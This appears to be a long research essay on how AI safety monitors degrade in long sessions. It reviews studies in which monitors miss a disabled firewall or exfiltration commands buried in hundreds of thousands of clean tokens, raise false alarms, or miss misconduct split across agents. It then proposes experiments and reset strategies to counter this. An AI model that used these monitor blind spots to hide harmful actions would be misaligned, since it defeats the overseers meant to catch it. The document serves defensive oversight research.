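Li and Ding's task also invites comparison more than monitoring does. All 30 proposals were in the context from the start, so the judge could compare each one with the whole set before giving its first verdict. A monitor in a turn-by-turn session can compare a trajectory only with earlier ones. Judging research proposals resembles allocating limited funding, where accepting one proposal leaves less money for the others, whereas a monitor can call any number of trajectories clean. In a monitoring session, dozens of pages separate one verdict from the next, which probably makes a habit of alternating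 weaker than it is in a list.

None of these studies had targets as rare as misconduct. Li and Ding's judges rejected between 31% and 43% of proposals, so their statistical model is based on short runs, and nobody knows whether it holds after 100 identical verdicts. If it did, the effect would be constant from the fourth trajectory of a clean run onwards, because the model uses at most the three previous verdicts. A monitor with Gemini's coefficients would judge the 200th trajectory of a clean run the same way as the first, because Gemini treated the first item as if it followed an acceptance. Its judgments would shift only after a flag, when it would be more likely to call the next trajectory clean.

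If Claude's coefficients for funding proposals applied to monitoring, a clean trajectory with a 5% chance of being flagged when reviewed first would have a 66% chance after three clean verdicts. No company would keep a monitor that behaved like this, so at least for Claude, we can't use the size of the effect on funding proposals to estimate its size in monitoring.

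## What does a long context do to a monitor, whatever the earlier verdicts were?

A long context can weaken a monitor even if it contains no earlier verdicts. Recent models missed a dangerous action much more often when hundreds of thousands of tokens of clean work came before it. In another test, longer records made clean runs look about as suspicious as bad ones. Monitors also did worse when they had to approve longer plans, rejecting nearly all of them, but this was largely because they couldn't see the results of the earlier steps, not because of the length itself.

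The context grows quickly during a session. If each trajectory has 21,800 tokens, the median in the set described earlier, the context passes 50,000 tokens during the third trajectory and 800,000 during the 37th.

### Clean work in front of a dangerous action

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program joined transcripts from unrelated work, so their test resembles a session. They started with a transcript from MonitorBench, a benchmark for monitors, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. They put clean transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in front of it. The monitor, whose prompt was modelled on Anthropic's, read everything and gave a single true-or-false verdict.

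When 800,000 tokens of clean activity came before the dangerous actions, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed those actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The thirtyfold rise must come from a monitor that originally missed 3.3% or less, since a miss rate can't exceed 100%. The monitor in the running example misses 20% of bad trajectories, and even doubling that would lower its hit rate from 80% to 60%.

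Monitors can miss even obviously dangerous actions in a long transcript. In a second test, the researchers added a malicious command to one of the agent's own commands in a clean transcript. The added command either sent some of the user's data to an outside server or downloaded and ran a script. All three models caught these commands much less often in long transcripts than in short ones, and none caught all of them at the longer length.

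Detection was worst when the action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model that did not reason before answering. It fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. The models could identify the obvious commands as malicious when the transcript ended right after them, but failed to pick them out once more text followed.

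More reasoning usually raised the detection rate, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the clean work came before the firewall transcript, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget it was given. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an older model, on transcripts with one-line attacks made it much better at finding similar attacks, but didn't significantly improve its detection of the firewall attack after long padding. The researchers suspect that the model had mainly learned to detect commands that look out of place.

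Misses clearly rose in these tests, but the change in false alarms is unknown. The researchers adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, and they did not measure the rate more precisely. The rate was too low for a fall to show, as in much research on human vigilance. A monitor that catches 80% of bad transcripts with a 2% false-alarm rate would catch only 42% if its criterion became strict enough to cut false alarms to 0.1%, even with no loss of sensitivity. So the extra misses could come from a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity or both.

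The test also differs from a session in that the monitor had to find one bad action anywhere in the text, rather than judge only the latest trajectory. A session should be easier, since the monitor knows where to look. But having the trajectory under review at the end of the context, as in a session, wouldn't be enough to prevent misses. The models still missed more bad actions when all the padding came first, which put the bad transcript at the very end.

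### Clean runs that look suspicious

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found what seems to be the opposite problem in much shorter records. In the task, an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. The monitor saw the agent's actions and their results and gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

Each bad run contained one of four violations: the agent paid an address one letter off from the right one, paid the wrong person, split a prohibited $9,500 transfer into three payments of $3,100, or spent money from a category the user had ruled out. Each bad run had a clean counterpart that differed only in the violation. The researchers lengthened the runs by inserting email and file searches, so that the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens, and tested seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations.

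The main measure is the suspicion gap, the average score of the bad runs minus the average score of the clean ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost nothing beyond 50,000 tokens. The decline was sharpest for the misspelled address and the split payments. For the other two violations, the monitor separated bad from clean runs poorly at every length.

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to suspicion of clean runs, and report that monitors scored clean runs higher than bad ones beyond 30,000 tokens. Such suspicion would mean more false alarms at any fixed cut-off, but the gap between the scores isn't enough to establish it. If bad runs average 4 and clean ones 2, the gap disappears whether the clean runs rise to 4 or the bad runs fall to 2. The researchers also set no cut-off for flagging, so their result doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

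The inserted searches may account for some of the suspicion. For three of the four violations, insertions made up more than half of the text in the longest runs, and the mix of tools was very different from the original. An agent that keeps searching through files during a simple payment task could seem odd at any length. However, the prompt told the monitor that access to available information is never suspicious, so it should have ignored the searches. In the split-payment runs, insertions made up only about 6% of the text even in the longest ones, yet the gap still collapsed, so the extra searches can't explain everything. But those runs must have been long for some other reason, and they may have differed in other ways too.

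Some monitors gave no verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge the split payments, apparently because it took the question for a request to help with money laundering. It refused every time in runs of up to 40,000 tokens and 80% to 87% of the time in longer ones, so length did not cause the refusals. An operator who counts refusals as "clean" will record misses, and one who counts them as flags will record false alarms.

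### Longer plans and missing results

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, measured both kinds of error directly. Their monitors had a different job, approving an agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out. To find out how many actions a monitor should review at once, the researchers compared batches of one, two, three, five and eight.

Each bad plan ended in one wrong action, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer hadn't asked for. Each also had a clean version that was identical except for that action. The monitor judged every plan in a separate call, so it never saw an earlier verdict. The table gives some of the results for an agent that handles retail orders, including results from a test in which the researchers restored information the monitor would normally lack.

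| Monitor | Actions reviewed | Bad plans rejected | Clean plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with results restored | 8 | 78.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 95.5% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 100% | 100% |

With longer reviews, the monitors raised far more false alarms and missed slightly fewer bad plans, so they would seem to have improved if tested only on bad plans. Opus 4.8 went from separating good and bad plans almost perfectly to rejecting everything. False alarms rose less in a second setting, where the agent wrote programs that used several apps. There, Opus 4.8 rejected 31% of clean plans when it reviewed one action and about 70% when it reviewed eight.

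Llama's signal-detection sensitivity in the retail setting fell from about 1.7 with two actions to 0.4 with eight, and its criterion dropped from about 0 to −1.7. These values are rough because there were only 31 clean retail plans. The researchers also asked the monitors how likely each plan was to contain an error and checked how well those scores ranked bad plans above clean ones. In the retail setting, the ranking got worse for every monitor. In the app setting, the researchers detected no such change between two and eight actions for most monitors, so the criterion seems to have moved there while sensitivity stayed about the same.

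The main cause was missing information. A monitor that reviews one action at a time can see the results of the earlier actions, but when it reviews eight at once, the agent hasn't carried out any of them yet. If the agent plans to look up an order and then change it, the monitor must approve the change without seeing what the look-up returned. The monitors were told never to treat a missing result as evidence of an error, but they increasingly rejected plans for that reason.

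When Han and colleagues gave Llama the real results of the earlier actions, its rejection rate for clean retail plans with eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29%, below its rate for single actions. When they added meaningless text instead, the rate was 96.8%. The longer plans contained fewer tokens than the shorter ones, because the withheld results had taken up more space than the list of actions, so length in tokens can't have caused the higher rejection rate for longer plans.

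Restoring the results helped less in the app setting, where it removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms. Fewer results could be restored there, and the researchers could not identify what caused the rest of the rise.

An offline monitor rarely has this problem, because it reads the full record, including all results, after the agent has finished. The problem could arise if the operator shortens long tool outputs to save space, or if a run continues work from an earlier one that the monitor can no longer see. The remedy in those cases would be to give the monitor more text.

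The same confusion can arise with agents. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, compared nine models on tasks of different lengths and found that their decline followed the number of steps rather than the length of the context. Limiting the context made the decline steeper. The number of steps may matter less for a monitor, because its wrong verdict on one trajectory doesn't alter what happened in the next, whereas an agent's early mistake can spoil its later steps.

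### Some monitors hold up and others don't

Even a short, complete record can also lack the information a monitor needs. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied an assistant that serves several customers and sometimes gives one customer's data to another. If the assistant tells a customer a plausible delivery address, the record alone may not show whose address it is. To find out, the monitor has to compare the run with a second one in which the other customer's data are different.

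Xu expresses the limit as a bound on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of clean records that the monitor passes:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of clean and bad records differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If leaked addresses look exactly like genuine ones, TV is 0 and a monitor that reads a single record can do no better than guessing, which scores 50%. When Xu lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns, monitors that read a single record stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%, because they were already at the level of guessing.

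Length could affect the results only once the monitors had a second run and a rule for comparing the two. Under those conditions, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns, falling from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. The other five monitors stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average across all seven declined smoothly, a pattern that no single monitor followed. Results on short sessions did not predict which two would fail, so an operator would have to test its own monitor at the length it plans to use.

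These results don't show whether misses or false alarms increased, because Xu reports only balanced accuracy. A monitor with 60% balanced accuracy could catch 20% of the leaks with no false alarms, or catch all of them while flagging 80% of clean sessions. All seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old by now.

Monitors can also overlook evidence in very short records. Xu tested two-line exchanges in which the leaked value was plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A simple program could detect every leak, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. A miss in a long record may therefore result from a vague instruction rather than the record's length.

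### How length can cause both kinds of error

Some tests may have produced misses and others suspicion because the monitors needed to find different things in the record. A command that sends private data to an unknown server is evidence of wrongdoing by itself. If the monitor overlooks that command among 800,000 tokens, the rest of the record looks clean, and the result is a miss.

Other actions can be judged only with information from elsewhere in the record. A payment to Jake is fine if an earlier email shows that the user owes him money, but a monitor that overlooks the email may flag it. A monitor can also miss a violation because it overlooks the rule that the action breaks. This explanation fits the firewall and payment tests, and Han and colleagues' monitors behaved similarly when the information was actually absent. But none of the researchers tested the explanation directly.

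Similar material elsewhere in the context makes mistakes more likely. *Context Rot* (2025), by the retrieval software company Chroma, tested 18 models on simple tasks and kept the difficulty fixed while the input grew. The models became less reliable, and their reliability fell further when the question and the relevant sentence were worded less similarly. Passages that only resembled the right answer caused further errors, especially in long inputs. A session of coding trajectories would contain many near-matches like these, such as the same command run with permission in one trajectory and without it in another.

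When unsure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Monitors built on different models might also differ when unsure, with one reporting "nothing found" and another raising a flag. Unlike the Anthropic Fellows researchers, Chroma found no clear effect of position. But the models it tested were told which fact to look for, whereas a monitor has to notice a bad action that nobody has described to it in advance.

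A third reason is that a longer record contains more places where something could look wrong. Suppose a monitor treats 800,000 tokens as 40 segments of 20,000 and flags the whole record if any one segment looks bad enough. With the sensitivity of the running example (d′ ≈ 2.49) and a false-alarm rate of 2% per segment, it would catch 67% of bad segments but also flag 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55% of entirely clean records.

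To keep false alarms at 2% for the whole record, the monitor would have to lower its false-alarm rate per segment to about 0.05%. It would then miss 79% of bad segments instead of 33%, a rise of about 2.4 times, which is already within the range that the Anthropic Fellows researchers found. So as the record grew, the same monitor could show a large rise in false alarms if its criterion stayed fixed, or in misses if its criterion became stricter, with no loss of sensitivity for any single segment.

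This arithmetic applies to one verdict on a whole long record. In a session, the monitor gives a separate verdict on each trajectory, so the number of places it has to check for each verdict doesn't grow as the session goes on, unless it counts something from an earlier trajectory against the current one. The monitor could still overlook evidence or confuse similar passages.

### Length without earlier verdicts

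None of these monitors had given a verdict before the one the researchers measured. In the firewall test, the monitor gave one answer about the combined transcript, and in the other three experiments, monitors judged each case separately. The errors therefore can't come from a monitor following its past verdicts, leaning away from them or expecting a quota of flags. In a session with earlier verdicts, these errors would come on top of any effect the verdicts have, and could strengthen or hide it. For example, a monitor whose criterion rose through assimilation would miss even more bad trajectories if length also made dangerous actions harder to notice.

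Length may not be the only cause of the extra misses in the firewall test, even though the context contained no verdicts, because the padding was also reassuring. After 800,000 tokens of honest work, a model might expect more of the same, reasonably or not, even if nobody had labelled that work "clean". In Yao and colleagues' experiment, however, good past cases made models stricter. If the honest work also made the firewall attack stand out by comparison, the effect was too weak to prevent the extra misses. Padding with meaningless text, as Han and colleagues did, would help to separate the effect of length from that of reassurance.

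The newest monitors in these experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, appear only in the test of longer plans, where length was not the cause. The evidence on very long transcripts comes from Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor has since moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, so the extra misses measured on Opus 4.6 may not be a good estimate for Opus 4.8.

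## What experiment could tell these kinds of drift apart?

An experiment has to vary the earlier verdicts, the context length and the monitor's instructions separately to tell these kinds of drift apart. In an ordinary clean session, the number of verdicts, the token count and the time since the last flag all grow together, so the session's records can't be used to tell which of them caused the drift. No published experiment seems to separate all of these factors for a monitor, but several have used parts of the design below.

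### Test pairs and ready-made sessions

The experiment starts with about 100 pairs of trajectories, each with a bad trajectory and a clean one that differ in one action. Han and colleagues built such pairs for their test of longer plans. They ran each wrong action in a copy of the environment and kept only those that the environment accepted, so a monitor couldn't recognise the bad trajectory by a command that would have failed.

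The monitor judges each twin in a fresh context and at positions 5, 50 and 150 of a session. The researchers write the earlier part of each session in advance, with 4, 49 or 149 clean trajectories and a recorded verdict after each. Each session has only one test trajectory, which comes last, so a bad case at position 5 can't affect the verdict at position 50. Both twins can follow copies of the same history, but they never share a context, because the monitor could then compare them.

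A monitor may give different verdicts on the same input, so the researchers also need to rerun some sessions unchanged. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, call the share of verdicts that differ between two such runs the floor. Only a difference above the floor can count as drift. The researchers should also compare verdicts case by case, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall rate. Bounite and Iklassov found that, in a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, changing a random seed changed the outcome of up to 17% of an agent's cases but moved the overall success rate of the attacks by at most 5 percentage points.

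A smaller set of live sessions, in which the monitor's own verdicts stay in its context, would show whether it drifts the same way it does with ready-made histories.

### What to change

The first thing to change is the recorded verdicts, while the trajectories stay the same. Flags in the record should be believable, so about 20 of the 149 earlier trajectories should be clean but borderline. The researchers then make four versions of the history:

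- no verdicts, with only a neutral acknowledgement after each trajectory;
- "clean" after every trajectory;
- flags on the first ten borderline trajectories;
- flags on the last ten borderline trajectories.

The two versions with flags have the same number of flags, so they differ only in how recent the last flag is. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue made a similar comparison in their study of judges, loan officers and umpires. If people were filling a quota, only the share of recent approvals should have mattered. But it also mattered whether an approval was the latest decision or an earlier one, which is hard to explain with a quota unless people remember only their last decision.

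Unlike in the accumulated-message experiment, the texts stayed the same when Kapetanovic and colleagues attached random earlier scores to them. In another test, on company data labelled by people, judges shown a wrong earlier label switched to it in about 10% of the cases they otherwise got right. But the random scores in the first test were all below the pass mark, so the judges may have graded lower because they followed the scores or because any mention of an earlier attempt made them harsher. To separate these explanations, a monitor experiment needs both favourable and unfavourable recorded verdicts.

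The second variable is the number of tokens. The researchers can trim the output of the agent's tools to make two versions of each earlier trajectory, a short one of about 2,000 tokens and a long one of about 6,000. Then 49 long trajectories and 149 short ones both come to just under 300,000 tokens, but the short ones involve about three times as many verdicts. The test trajectory should stay the same length so that the monitor always has the same evidence about it. The results would apply only to sessions with short or shortened trajectories, since 150 full-length ones would not fit into a million-token window.

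The third is the prompt. In half of the sessions, it states that 1% of trajectories are bad and that each is independent of the others. In the rest, it mentions neither. Without this comparison, the researchers could mistake sensible learning for an error. In the running example, a monitor that starts with the Beta(1, 99) prior and treats 149 "clean" verdicts as correct should drop from an 80% hit rate to about 68%, while one told both facts should stay at 80%.

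### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions when everything else stays the same. "Flags" means flags on both twins, because a change in the criterion affects clean and bad trajectories alike.

| Explanation | Longer since the last flag | More tokens, same verdicts | Prevalence and independence stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota expectation | Flags become likelier | No change | Effect may persist |
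| Assimilation | Flags become rarer | No change | Effect may persist |
| Avoiding the last verdict | Flags are rarer just after a flag, then return to normal | No change | Effect may persist |
| Rational learning | Flags become rarer if the clean run is evidence of lower prevalence | No change | Effect disappears |
| Length degradation | No change | Monitor separates the twins less well | No change |

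Some forms of these explanations depend on how many flags the monitor has raised, not when it raised them. A monitor that expects a certain number of flags in the whole session should flag more readily after the all-clean history than after either history with ten flags. If it estimates a constant prevalence from its verdicts, it should flag less readily after the all-clean history, and the order of the ten flags shouldn't matter. Recent flags should carry more weight only if prevalence may change or bad cases may cluster, and the statement in the prompt rules out both.

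The table leaves out comparison with earlier conduct because relabelling the same trajectories can't reveal it. Testing for this requires another history with no recorded verdicts, in which the agents behave worse. If the monitor flags less after this history than after the clean one without verdicts, it is probably judging each agent against the others.

Researchers should decide in advance how large a change counts as drift. Han and colleagues did this for the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They counted a change of more than 10 points as real if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, concluded there was no change if the interval was entirely within 5 points of zero, and treated anything else as inconclusive. A rule like this prevents researchers from reporting "no drift" when they have tested too few cases.

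### The regression

A regression can estimate all of these effects together. This one extends the model that Li and Ding fitted to their judges:

log-odds of a flag = αᵢ + β₁V₁ + β₂V₂ + β₃V₃ + γG + δT + κ(T × B) + uₛ

- αᵢ is the item effect, here how suspicious the monitor finds the trajectory. Each twin has its own, so a difficult case at position 150 doesn't look like drift.
- V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the last three verdicts, each 1 for a flag and 0 for "clean". A negative β means that the monitor leans away from a recent verdict, and a positive β means that it leans towards it.
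- G is the time since the last flag, counted in doublings of the number of trajectories. If there has been no flag, it counts from the start of the session. A positive γ fits a quota expectation and a negative one fits assimilation.
- T is the number of tokens in the context. δ measures whether a longer context makes the monitor flag clean trajectories more or less often.
- B is 1 for a bad trajectory and 0 for a clean one. A negative κ means that the gap between bad and clean trajectories shrinks as the context grows, which is a loss of sensitivity.
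- uₛ is the session effect, the counterpart of Li and Ding's batch shift, which all test cases with the same history share.

Suppose γ is 0.2 and the time since the last flag grows from 10 trajectories to 80. That is three doublings, so the log-odds of a flag rise by 0.6. A clean trajectory's chance of being flagged would then rise from 5% to 8.8%, and a bad one's from 80% to 88%.

Fitting the regression separately for the two prompts shows whether β and γ shrink when the monitor knows the prevalence. Sessions without recorded verdicts have no values for V and G, so the researchers would analyze those sessions separately to estimate the effect of length.

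Many clean twins will never receive a flag, so their αᵢ will have no finite estimate. Li and Ding suggest a weak prior to keep such estimates within reasonable limits. But a trajectory that always gets the same verdict still adds very little information to the regression, which is one reason to collect suspicion scores.

### Scores show changes that verdicts hide

Scores would show that the monitor was getting worse at telling bad trajectories from clean ones long before the hit rate changed. Suppose the operator flags trajectories that score at least 7 out of 10. If a bad trajectory's score drops from 10 to 7 and its clean twin's rises from 2 to 6, both verdicts stay the same, even though the gap between the scores has shrunk from 8 points to 1.

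Scores also help to separate a loss of sensitivity from a shift in the criterion. Han and colleagues measured how well their monitors' scores ranked bad plans above clean ones with this formula:

AUC = P(bad score > clean score) + ½ P(equal scores)

AUC, the area under the curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If every score falls by one point and none reaches the end of the scale, the AUC stays the same even though the criterion has risen. With the two bell curves used earlier, a d′ of 2.49 gives an AUC of 0.96 and a d′ of 1.5 gives 0.86.

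The firewall test in *Classifier context rot*, described earlier, used yes/no answers, so the researchers warn that differences between their models could come from calibration. The monitors in *All Monitoring Papers*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead give a severity score from 1 to 10.

If the monitor's earlier scores stay in the context, they could anchor later ones. The histories in this experiment should therefore contain only verdicts, and the monitor should score only the test trajectory.

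### How many test cases?

Suppose the researchers want to distinguish a hit rate of 90% at position 5 from one of 75% at position 150. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of bad cases they need at each position is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.75)² ≈ 97

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% test, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and the middle bracket measures the random variation in the two hit rates. A slightly more exact formula gives 100. Fewer may be enough if the same cases appear at both positions. For example, about 65 would be enough if 17% of the cases go from caught to missed and 2% go the other way.

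Smaller changes take far more cases to detect. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75%, the size that the accumulated-message experiment suggests after mostly "acceptable" verdicts, would take about 1,100 bad cases at each position. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 5% to 10% would take about 430 clean cases at each position. The 100 clean twins are too few for this, so the researchers should add clean trajectories that have no bad twin.

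Cases that share a history add less information than cases with separate histories, because the same history may make the monitor harsher towards all of them. The required number of cases is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per history and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's verdicts on cases with the same history. With ten cases per history and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the researchers need 190 bad cases instead of 100.

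The same correction applies to repeated tests of one item. In the accumulated-message experiment, 8,387 measurements on 63 items contained about as much information as 870 independent ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues had 185,271 valid answers but only 20 texts, so they based their confidence intervals on the variation between texts. A monitor's operator who ran each case a hundred times would learn a great deal about those cases but little about new ones.

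Three positions, four versions of the verdicts, two lengths and two prompts make 48 conditions, and fresh contexts with each prompt add two more. Testing 100 pairs in all 50 conditions takes 10,000 verdicts and about 2.6 billion input tokens per monitor. Caching would reduce the cost, since many test cases can follow the same stored history.

### Traps

Sorting the items by their expected verdict can make a monitor with no memory seem to drift. In a follow-up to the accumulated-message experiment, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with the clearly good ones first and the clearly bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14, about where the clearly bad items began. As chutapp acknowledges, the models could have produced much the same curve if they had judged each item in a fresh context. Using different test cases at different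 positions is also risky, so every pair should appear at every position.

Fixed sets can create false signs of compensation, and the fixed set of 30 proposals produced some of the gap in Li and Ding's raw figures. A related bias appears even with independent events. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved that a common way of measuring what follows a streak is biased in short sequences. If someone tosses a fair coin three times, notes the share of heads among the tosses that follow a head, and averages this share over many sequences, the result is 42%, not 50%. Their supplement (2018) attributes part of this bias to an effect like drawing without replacement and part to overlapping streaks.

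A researcher who calculated the flag rate after a flag in each live session and then averaged those rates across sessions would make the same mistake. Gelman (2017) points out in *More hot hand* that a regression on the last outcome doesn't automatically avoid it. Ready-made histories avoid this mistake because the researchers choose the earlier verdicts. For live sessions, researchers can simulate a monitor with no memory and run the same analysis on its verdicts to see how much compensation appears.

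Answers that software can't read as a verdict may also distort the results. In the accumulated-message experiment, 9.7% of answers were unreadable without a history, compared with 6.3% to 7.4% with one. The reported overall effect of 0.17 standard deviations could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on what those answers would have been. The first version of the software also favoured "no", and correcting it changed 1,643 answers from "no" to "yes". *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) keeps "invalid" as a separate outcome, which is safer than counting such answers as "clean".

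Accuracy is a poor measure when bad cases are rare. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models label tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the models, accuracy fell by less than 2 points between single tweets and batches of 100. But at 1% prevalence, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, so a monitor could show a similarly small drop while missing every bad case. The study also used only one random order, and some results for the largest batches came from just one or two replies, too few to separate the effect of batch size from that of an unusually harsh or lenient batch.

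In live traffic, the agents themselves may change during a session. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue faced a similar problem with asylum cases and controlled for the recent approval rates of other judges in the same court. Researchers can do the equivalent for a monitor by having a second copy review the same trajectories, each in a fresh context. If both copies start to flag more, the agents have probably changed. The monitor can also change, for example if its provider updates the model, so researchers should mix the conditions over time instead of finishing one before starting the next.

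Too many bad cases in a session would give the monitor evidence that bad cases are common. But if only 1% of trajectories are bad, finding 100 bad cases at position 150 would take about 10,000 live sessions. Ready-made sessions avoid both problems because each contains at most one bad trajectory, at the end, and gives the monitor no evidence that half of all the test cases are bad. The share of flags that are correct still needs adjusting for the prevalence in real traffic. For the monitor in the running example, 94% of the flags on the test pairs would be correct, compared with about one in seven in deployment.

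## Does clearing the context remove the drift?

Clearing the context after every trajectory prevents earlier trajectories and verdicts from influencing the next verdict. Clearing it less often removes only part of the drift, and carrying over a summary may reintroduce the earlier verdicts.

For full-length trajectories, clearing the context before each review also costs less than reviewing many in one session. The main drawback is that the monitor loses information from earlier runs, so it can't detect misconduct spread over several runs and has no recent examples of ordinary behaviour for comparison.

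### How often to reset

Clearing the context helps only if the monitor has no other source of information about earlier verdicts. A shared results file that it can open is one such source, and so is a prompt that mentions how many flags the team has had today.

An operator could also reset after every k trajectories, which works well if the drift builds up slowly. Suppose the monitor in the running example starts with the Beta(1, 99) prior and treats its "clean" verdicts as correct. Without resets, its hit rate falls from 80% to about 65% after 200 clean trajectories. With a reset every ten trajectories, it has at most nine earlier clean ones in its context, and its hit rate stays at about 79% or higher.

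Periodic resets work badly against fast drift. In the accumulated-message experiment, most judges shifted about as much after 5 earlier verdicts as after 50. If a monitor does the same, a reset every 50 trajectories leaves 45 of every 50 exposed to the full shift, and a reset every 10 leaves half exposed. Even a reset every 5 may not be enough, because chutapp tested no history shorter than 5 verdicts, and the model that Li and Ding fitted to Gemini needed only the last verdict.

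Periodic resets limit the length of the context. Ten trajectories of 30,000 tokens each take up about 300,000 tokens, well short of the 800,000 at which monitors missed many more dangerous actions. Similarly, in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), four open models searching for information gave up or offered uncertain answers too early as their contexts grew, and managing the context reduced the problem.

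But periodic resets could also make the monitor's criterion less consistent. If monitors judge the first item differently from the rest, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Li and Ding's experiment, resetting every ten trajectories would make them judge one in ten by a different standard. If the operator resets the monitor before every trajectory, each one comes first, so the effect is constant and the operator can adjust the cut-off for it. However, the effect may be different in a monitor that has read only one trajectory, because Li and Ding's judges could see the whole batch from the start.

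### Carrying a summary across the reset

Coding agents already use resets with summaries, which developers call context compaction. When the context is nearly full, the software asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out does not reach the model in later steps.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) looked at what coding agents lose when their context is summarized. The agents could recover their goal and progress by rereading their files, but they lost some of the rules that existed only in the context. Saving the full old context to a file did not consistently work better than the ordinary summary.

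An operator can easily stop a monitor from losing its rules by putting the complete instructions at the start of every new context. Information carried over from earlier contexts is a harder problem. A summary such as "180 reviewed, 178 clean, 2 flagged" gives a monitor enough information to form a quota expectation or to assume that the next trajectory is clean.

Reducing the history to a tally may not weaken its influence either. In the coin experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues, the weight open models gave to old flips varied more when they saw only the counts, and was sometimes far too high.

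The operator could leave out the verdicts and keep only descriptions of what the agents did. That would remove the tally, but the monitor could still compare each agent with the earlier ones. In Yao and colleagues' refund experiment, good past cases made models stricter even when no decisions were attached. No published experiment seems to have tested such summaries on a monitor. Until one does, it seems safest to carry over only specific facts that a later review might need, such as which run created a user account.

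### What each arrangement costs

Suppose a monitor has to review 20 trajectories of 30,000 tokens each, and its instructions take up 3,000 tokens. With n trajectories of L tokens, instructions of I tokens and a reset every k trajectories, the model processes

nI + nL(k + 1)/2

input tokens, ignoring the short verdicts. A fresh context each time (k = 1) comes to 660,000 tokens, and a session without resets (k = 20) comes to 6.36 million.

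The table's figures for operators who use caching are based on the assumptions that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and that new contexts can reuse the cached instructions. Actual discounts vary by provider.

| Arrangement | Tokens processed | Full-price equivalent with caching | Longest context | Trajectories with five or more earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context each time | 660,000 | 609,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
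| Reset every 5 | 1,860,000 | 729,000 | 153,000 | 0 |
| Reset every 10 | 3,360,000 | 879,000 | 303,000 | 10 |
| Session without resets | 6,360,000 | 1,179,000 | 603,000 | 15 |
| All 20 in one prompt | 603,000 | 603,000 | 603,000 | 15 |

Even with caching, the session costs almost twice as much as separate reviews. Putting everything into one prompt is the cheapest option, but it saves only 9% compared with separate reviews, and less than 1% if the operator caches the instructions.

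This seems to contradict chutapp, who describes fresh contexts as more expensive, and Li and Ding, who give shorter prompts as one reason for judging items in batches. The difference comes from the length of the items. If the 20 items were 300-token comments, fresh contexts would take 66,000 tokens, or 14,700 with the instructions cached, while a single prompt would take 9,000.

A turn-by-turn session would cost the equivalent of 20,400 tokens for the same comments, so it isn't the cheapest option for short items either.

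For operators who can't afford a fresh context for every item, chutapp suggests using one only for items on which the model is uncertain. That could make sense for short comments, but with full-length trajectories, keeping the other items in a shared context would save almost nothing.

### What separate reviews miss

Some misconduct is visible only when several records are read together, so a monitor that reads each one separately would miss it even with a better model or a clearer prompt. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of an agent that divides a harmful task among several others, so that no single agent's record shows the harm.

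Brown and colleagues built a system that reads conversations jointly, and it caught more spread-out attacks than standard monitors did. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of these attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the joint system caught 81% to 87%, compared with 75% for a standard monitor at a similar false-alarm rate.

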